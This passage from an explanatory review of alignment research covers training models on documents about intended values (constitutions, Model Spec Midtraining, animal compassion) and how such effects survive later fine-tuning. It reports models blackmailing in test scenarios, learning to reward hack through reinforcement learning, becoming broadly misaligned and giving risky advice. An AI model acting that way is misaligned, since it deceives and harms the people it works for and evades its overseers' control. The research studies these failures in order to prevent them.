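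Kutasov and colleagues then gave four versions of a smaller model the same reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. But the training tasks targeted harmlessness, so they rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described, whereas the shipping experiment rewarded choices that opposed the charter. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

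The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether knowing a principle predicts following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also did better on the blackmail test. Their models had seen different documents but had similar fine-tuning afterwards, whereas the two GLM-4.5-Air models had seen the same documents and were fine-tuned differently. Knowledge tests may therefore measure how well the documents worked but not what later training has undone.

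Even the Claude models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues infer that the models did not fully identify with the character in the documents. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

A related method, Model Spec Midtraining, trains a model on documents explaining its intended values and then fine-tunes it on examples of them. Chloe Li and colleagues published it in 2026, and Baines and colleagues reproduced several of the experiments. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, in tests similar to the blackmail scenario:

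| Examples that oppose the intended values (%) | With documents (%) | Without documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 44 |
| 2 | 31 | 65 |

The documents helped even when the data included opposing examples. Two per cent conflicting data did less damage here than in the shipping task, probably because the other 98 per cent supported the documents instead of being ambiguous. But with 20 per cent opposing examples, the rate reached 67 per cent, the same as for the original assistant. A newer model, Qwen3-32B, reached its original rate only with 80 per cent opposing examples.

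Baines and colleagues also checked whether documents change what a model learns from later examples, or simply add an effect of their own. In this experiment, documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to support for America, and fine-tuning then taught the model to favour cream cheese. They calculated:

interaction = effect of the documents with cream cheese examples − effect of the documents without them

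A positive result means the documents led the model to draw a broader lesson from the examples. Testing two values in each of six models gave twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero.

### Later training on unrelated subjects

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

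On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the models still ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the differences mostly disappeared, except in the blackmail test, where the model trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. In some other tests, the bad examples led to better behaviour. The effects of the same kind of documents had survived post-training in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, but the researchers measured that mainly with the multiple-choice questions.

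*Alignment midtraining for animals* compared documents directly with fine-tuning, which makes it a useful test of the durability claim. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on documents that favoured compassion for animals, and another on questions and answers with the same aim. Both then trained on unrelated instructions. The scores are from a test of moral reasoning about animals, in per cent:

| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
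|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but it was gone after 5,000 examples. The model trained on them had also seen about 27 times as much relevant text, so even the early advantage may not come from the format. A model trained on documents about animals showed more compassion for humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference survived further instruction training.

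### Documents that prepare a model for bad data

Documents could try to prepare a model for later training that may conflict with a principle. The charter documents never mentioned the profit rule, so they did not do this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to reward hack. They hoped the models would learn to exploit flawed tasks without becoming misaligned in general.

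The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned. As with the charter, their stated views poorly predicted how later training would affect them. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents have predictable effects when they add a new association but don't reliably override an existing one, such as the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic had reportedly broken this link with documents, so the result may depend on the scale of training or the documents used.

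Linking bad behaviour to a new token worked better. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) report the Nemotron 120B experiment, in which documents described misbehaviour as confined to a special mode with its own token. They fine-tuned the model on risky advice with that token in the prompt, then tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same fine-tuning prompts but had not been trained on the documents. Their rates of misalignment on other subjects were 17 and 41 per cent respectively.

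The separation was incomplete, because prompts resembling the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The results also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give harmful advice was simpler and reduced risky advice further, without any special documents.
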